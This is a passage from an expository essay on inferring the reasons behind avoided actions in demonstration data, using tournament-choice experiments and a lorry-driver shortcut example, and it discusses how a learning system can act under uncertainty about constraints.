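If m were 57%, then 43% of the gap would remain even if nobody had any feelings about competing. Adding participants would only make the wrong figure more precise, but asking everyone twice would help. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, the correlation between the answers within each sex is an estimate of m, which the researcher can use to correct the result.

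Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, used repeated surveys of Caltech students to study measurement noise. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for this noise. An earlier version of their work had shown that noisy measures of confidence and risk aversion lead researchers to overestimate the taste for competition.

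Another solution is to change the choice itself instead of adding controls. Van Veldhuizen (2022), in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, did this and concluded that differences in risk attitudes and self-confidence explain the whole gap. As Van Veldhuizen's 2017 working paper describes, 140 participants first stated their chance of winning a tournament like the one above. Later they chose between a sure payment and a lottery with the same chance of winning and the same prize as the tournament. If women had avoided the tournament because they disliked competing, the gender gap should have been smaller for the lottery. The gap was 37 points for the lottery and 33 for the tournament.

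He then changed the chances in the lottery. When men faced the chances that equally ranked women had stated, the gap fell to 22 points, and when everyone faced their true chances, it fell to 9. By this calculation, overconfidence accounts for 48% of the original gap, risk aversion for 28%, and the interaction between the two for 37%. The estimate for the taste for competition, −13%, is not distinguishable from zero.

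With 140 people, the result doesn't rule out a small taste for competition, and the method still relies on what people said about their chances. But the result clearly rejects the 69% of the gap that earlier studies, on average, attributed to that taste, and most of what looked like a separate preference was misjudgement and ordinary caution.

Constraint inference can lead to the same mistake, because it attributes avoidance to a constraint when the known reward doesn't explain it. Suppose drivers at one depot use the shortcut on 60 percentage points fewer trips than drivers at another, only because they are more afraid of the hairpins. The haulier measures this fear with a questionnaire for which m is 50%. After he controls for the answers, a 30-point difference remains, and he may conclude that the first depot has a stricter rule.

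### The same experiment for the lorry driver

The haulier could instead remove each of the driver's possible reasons. He would first show every driver the shortcut on a map, to rule out ignorance of the road. On randomly chosen days he would then offer one of the following:

- a written exemption from any ban on lorries
- free insurance, which pays a driver who gets stuck the equivalent of 500 minutes
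- the same insurance at a premium equal to her own average loss
- a refund of the toll
- assistance from software that takes the hairpins and lowers her chance of getting stuck to 1%.

The table shows what the shortcut would be worth, in minutes, to drivers who each have one reason for avoiding it. As before, the driver who dislikes the toll faces no risk of getting stuck.

| Reason for avoidance | Exemption | Free insurance | Insurance at her own rate | Toll refund | Assistance |
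|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | +10 | stays away | stays away | stays away | stays away |
| Risk aversion | −20 | +20 | +10 | −20 | −1 |
| Cost | −5 | −5 | −5 | +20 | −5 |
| Lack of skill | −30 | +20 | −30 | −30 | +15 |
| Misjudgement | −30 | +20 | +15 | −30 | +15 |

With free insurance, both the cautious driver and the unskilled one will take the risk, because neither loses anything by getting stuck. Offering insurance therefore shows that the risk matters to a driver, but not whether she is unusually likely to get stuck or unusually averse to the risk.

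Charging for the insurance distinguishes the cautious driver from the unskilled one. The cautious driver gets stuck on 2% of trips, so her premium is 10 minutes and the shortcut is worth 20 − 10 = +10. The unskilled driver gets stuck on 10%, so her premium is 50 minutes and the shortcut is worth 20 − 50 = −30. The driver who wrongly believes she gets stuck on 10% of trips actually gets stuck on 1%, so her premium is only 5 minutes. She would consider the insurance a bargain and start using the road.

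To set these premiums, the haulier has to estimate, in a simulator or on other passes, how often each driver would get stuck. The drawback of free insurance is that a fully insured driver has less reason to be careful.

Insurance like that in Ghana avoids both problems. Suppose ice causes all of the cautious driver's 2% risk of getting stuck, but only 2 percentage points of the unskilled driver's 10% risk. The haulier gives both drivers free insurance that pays out whenever a sensor on the pass detects ice and the lorry gets stuck. The shortcut is then worth +20 to the cautious driver. The unskilled driver still has an uninsured 8% risk, so it is worth 20 − 40 = −20 to her. The haulier doesn't need to know either driver's failure rate.

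But the sensor has to be reliable. If it missed half of the icy days on which the cautious driver would get stuck, she would still have an uninsured risk of 1%. She considers that as bad as losing about 21 minutes, so she would stay on the main road and appear not to care about insurance. Farmers in Ghana faced a similar problem, because a distant rain gauge could miss a drought on their own land.

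Some of the differences in the table are also too small to show up quickly. With σ at 5 minutes, the cautious driver would use the shortcut on 45% of days with assistance, and the misjudging driver on 95%. It takes enough days to tell these apart that a driver may learn more about the road from crossing it in the meantime, so the haulier should randomise the order of the offers and compare drivers' first responses as well as their averages.

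### When one reason is enough without the others

Removing one reason for avoiding an option may change nothing, because another reason may be enough on its own. Suppose a shortcut would save a lorry driver 20 minutes, but it is closed to lorries and she minds its toll as much as losing 25 minutes. She obeys the ban. An exemption alone leaves the shortcut worth −5 minutes to her, and a toll refund alone leaves it forbidden, so she avoids it in both cases. A haulier who tried each offer separately would conclude that neither the ban nor the toll mattered. With both offers together, the shortcut is worth +20 minutes and she takes it.

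The opposite can also happen. The driver who faces an 8-minute penalty and believes the risk is 2.5% stays away only because of the two together, so removing either one would persuade her. If the haulier had tested only the penalty, he would have mistaken it for the whole explanation.

With four offers that he can make or withhold (exemption, free insurance, refund and assistance), there are 16 combinations. He can learn most of what he needs from ten of them:

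1. On ordinary days, make no offer.
2. Make each of the four offers alone.
3. Make all four at once.
4. Make all but one, leaving out each in turn.

If the driver takes the shortcut with all four offers but returns to the main road when one is missing, the reason that offer removes is enough on its own to keep her off the shortcut. The driver who faces a ban and a toll returns to the main road if either the exemption or the refund is missing, and neither offer alone gets her to take the shortcut. For the driver whose penalty and believed risk only matter together, removing either one is enough to get her to take the shortcut, so leaving out one offer makes no difference.

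Either free insurance or assistance can make up for a lack of skill, so if the driver needs only one of them, leaving out the other won't bring her back to the main road. The haulier then has to leave out both at once, which adds an eleventh combination.

Combinations of reasons also affect how much of the avoidance a researcher attributes to each one. In van Veldhuizen's experiment, people who were nearly certain to lose would refuse the tournament whatever their attitude to risk, so caution mattered more among overconfident participants. He attributes a 37% share to the combination rather than to either reason alone. Some of the avoidance will also belong to the combination when drivers would worry about ice only if they didn't already think the road was closed.

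One offer can change how people respond to another. At one subsidised price, 78% of the farmers who had received cash bought rainfall insurance, compared with 70% of those who had not. Karlan and colleagues suggest that the cash may have made farmers trust the insurance more, or that some bought it to repay a favour. A driver who has just received a toll refund might be more willing to believe that the haulier will pay if she gets stuck.

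### Permission as a sign of safety

An exemption is the hardest offer to interpret, because a driver may take it as evidence that the road is safe. If a letter from the authorities lowers the misjudging driver's estimate of the risk from 10% to below 4%, she will start crossing, and the haulier will wrongly conclude that she had been obeying a ban.

The letter should therefore explain why the driver received it. If the authorities allocate a fixed number of exemptions by lottery, and say so, winning one is no evidence about the hairpins. The haulier can also give some drivers only the breakdown figures, and others the same figures with an exemption. If the figures alone change a driver's mind, she had misjudged the risk.

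Some of the estimates from Ghana are valid only under a similar assumption, that the offer of insurance didn't change what farmers believed about the returns to farming. The researchers consider this reasonable because the sellers gave no farming advice. A haulier could make the same argument if he gave no advice about the route with his offers, although drivers may still wonder why he is suddenly insuring them.

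Sometimes nobody should lift the ban, for example if the authorities closed the pass because of falling rocks, or if a factory forbids workers to reach into a running press. The haulier can safely lift the ban in a simulator, but a driver may cross there only because simulated rocks don't frighten her. Her choice is more informative if she loses real pay when the simulated lorry gets stuck, and if the haulier changes only the simulated ban.

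He could also leave the ban in place on the real road and try to remove every other reason to avoid the pass, with insurance, a refund and assistance. If she still kept to the main road, a ban would become more plausible. But as in the tournament, this wouldn't prove that she was obeying the law, because she could be responding to something he measured badly or didn't think of, such as poor phone reception on the pass.

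### Fitting several explanations to archived data

It is too late to offer insurance to the demonstrators in the many datasets that already exist, but an analyst can still fit a model that includes several reasons at once. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for this. In it, a planner turns a person's aims, beliefs and limitations into behaviour, and an inverse planner searches for those that best reproduce the recorded behaviour.

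The paper compares 13 families of earlier methods, of which only five allow people to have their own beliefs about the dynamics. In its own example, a person seeks a high reward but incurs a penalty for departing from default ways of acting, picturing the environment and interpreting what she observes. The sizes of these penalties describe how flexible she is and how biased her beliefs are.

The analyst chooses which parts of the model to fix and which to estimate, and when the log is empty, that choice can determine the answer. Depending on what he fixes, he will find either a false belief about the risk or a dislike of the road, and both models will fit perfectly. He also has to specify the available actions in advance, so he won't discover a ban unless he includes it as a possibility.

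Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, calculate a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. In one of their examples, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows it would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. If the model assumes that she expected the noodle shop to be open, it infers that she likes noodles; otherwise, her route provides no evidence about whether she does.

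In another example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed. This suggests that the model can draw conclusions much as people do, but not that either is right, because the person was invented.

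For the driver, such a model would return a wide range of explanations. Suppose the analyst allows a dislike of the road between 0 and 60 minutes and a believed risk between 0 and 10%, and treats all combinations as equally likely. The believed risk is then worth between 0 and 50 minutes to the driver. If she always takes the better road, her empty log rules out only the one-fifteenth of combinations that add up to less than 20 minutes. If she then accepts a bonus worth 10 minutes, the sum must lie between 20 and 30 minutes, but the dislike could still account for anywhere from none to all of it.

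### How many kinds of driver the data can separate

A depot's records may also combine drivers with different reasons. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study when the share of each type of person can be worked out from everyone's choices together. They write

p = Mπ,

where p lists how often the whole group chooses each option, π lists the share of each type, and M contains the probability that each type chooses each option. The analyst has to know in advance only which of these probabilities are zero.

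They prove that a change in the mix of types will almost always change the group's choices if each type can be assigned a different option that it might choose. This requires at least as many options as types. If no such assignment exists, some changes in the mix do not affect the group's choices.

Two roads aren't enough for the mountain depot. Drivers who obey a ban, fear the risk, dislike the toll or lack the skill all choose the main road, so replacing ten cautious drivers with ten unskilled ones leaves the records unchanged. More trips can't solve this, but more options might. The haulier could let drivers choose each morning among five:

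| Option | Type assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Main road | obeys a ban |
| Shortcut with insurance at her own rate | cautious |
| Shortcut with a toll refund | dislikes the toll |
| Shortcut with assistance | lacks the skill |
| Shortcut with no help | has no reason to avoid it |

Each type now has its own option. If the haulier adds drivers who misjudge the risk, there are six types and only five options, so he would need a sixth option, such as a crossing after a briefing on the true odds.

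The theorem shows that different mixes produce different choices for given values of the probabilities in M. This limits its use with archived data, because one day's pooled choices don't reveal those values. If 20% of drivers choose the insured crossing, perhaps 20% are cautious and always choose it, or 40% are cautious and choose it half the time. Kops and colleagues show that observing people on several occasions can identify both the mix and the probabilities, under stronger conditions. A collector should therefore label each recording with an anonymous number for its demonstrator instead of pooling the recordings.

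### Changes that nobody planned, and asking people why

Archived data sometimes contain natural experiments. A government may abolish a toll, a firm may buy lorries with better brakes, or the rules on a pass may differ on either side of a border. If drivers start using a road on the day its toll ends, and drivers on comparable roads don't change their habits, the toll was probably keeping them away.

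These changes seldom affect just one reason. Authorities usually reopen a mountain road after repairing it, so the road becomes legal and safe to use at the same time. Abolishing a toll may bring more traffic, which cancels part of the saving. The analyst has to look for changes with causes unrelated to the road, such as a court ruling that strikes down all lorry bans in a region.

Even from a clean change, an analyst learns mainly about the people who respond to it. Karlan and colleagues warn that farmers who buy insurance at a high price may differ from those who buy it only at a low price, so insurance may affect the two groups differently. If a tenth of the drivers respond to a small cut in the toll, the analyst has learned little about the rest.

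If the demonstrators are still available, the simplest method is to ask them why they avoided the road. Their answers deserve some weight, but the most common answer may not be the most important reason. The farmers in Ghana most often blamed a lack of money, yet cash affected their total spending much less than insurance did. They also mentioned the rain, which was the right reason, but less often. It may work better to ask drivers about specific changes, such as whether they would take the shortcut if somebody else paid the toll. Drivers can also report things that no log contains, such as a former manager telling them never to use the shortcut.

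### Acting before the reason is known

Several explanations may still fit the evidence when the driverless lorry has to choose a road. One approach is to choose an option that is acceptable under all of them. In the mountain shortcut example, that usually means staying on the main road, which breaks no rule and exposes nobody to a risk they might object to.

The designer doesn't have to separate explanations that call for the same action. A lorry that gets stuck on 1% of trips should use the shortcut whether the human driver lacked skill, misjudged the risk or never noticed the turning. The designer only has to find out whether the road is closed, whether there is a toll and how much risk the owner accepts. He can often look these up or ask about them without learning anything more about the driver.

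If the road turns out to be open, caution adds an average of 15 minutes to each trip, or more than 62 hours a year over 250 trips. Suppose the evidence leaves a 2% chance that the road is closed, and the designer allows at most a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. The lorry must then stay on the main road, even though the other road is probably open.

Asking the authorities about the shortcut can take much less time than the lorry would lose by avoiding it. If asking takes half an hour, and there is an even chance that the lorry can then use the shortcut, the enquiry saves 7.5 minutes per trip on average and makes up the half hour after four trips. The designer can also look for a safer version of the action. With a permit and a recovery truck on call, the lorry could cross without breaking a rule, and even a cautious owner would probably accept the risk. An unexpected toll would then delay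 the lorry by a few minutes.

Limiting a robot to what people did can be unsafe. Operators may never have pressed its emergency stop in a thousand recordings because there was no emergency. A learner that avoided the button because it might be forbidden would keep the robot running when it should stop. If the button might also have been off limits for a good reason, no choice is acceptable under every explanation, so the designer has to weigh how likely each explanation is or have the robot call a person.

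The work also grows with the number of actions missing from the demonstrations. Evans and colleagues recommend that a system remain uncertain about people's preferences when their behaviour is ambiguous, but a learner that stays cautious about everything it has never seen will do little more than copy the demonstrations. The designer can limit the work by investigating the actions that would save the most if they turned out to be allowed. For example, the designer could phone to ask about the shortcut, but not about a lay-by that would save ten seconds.
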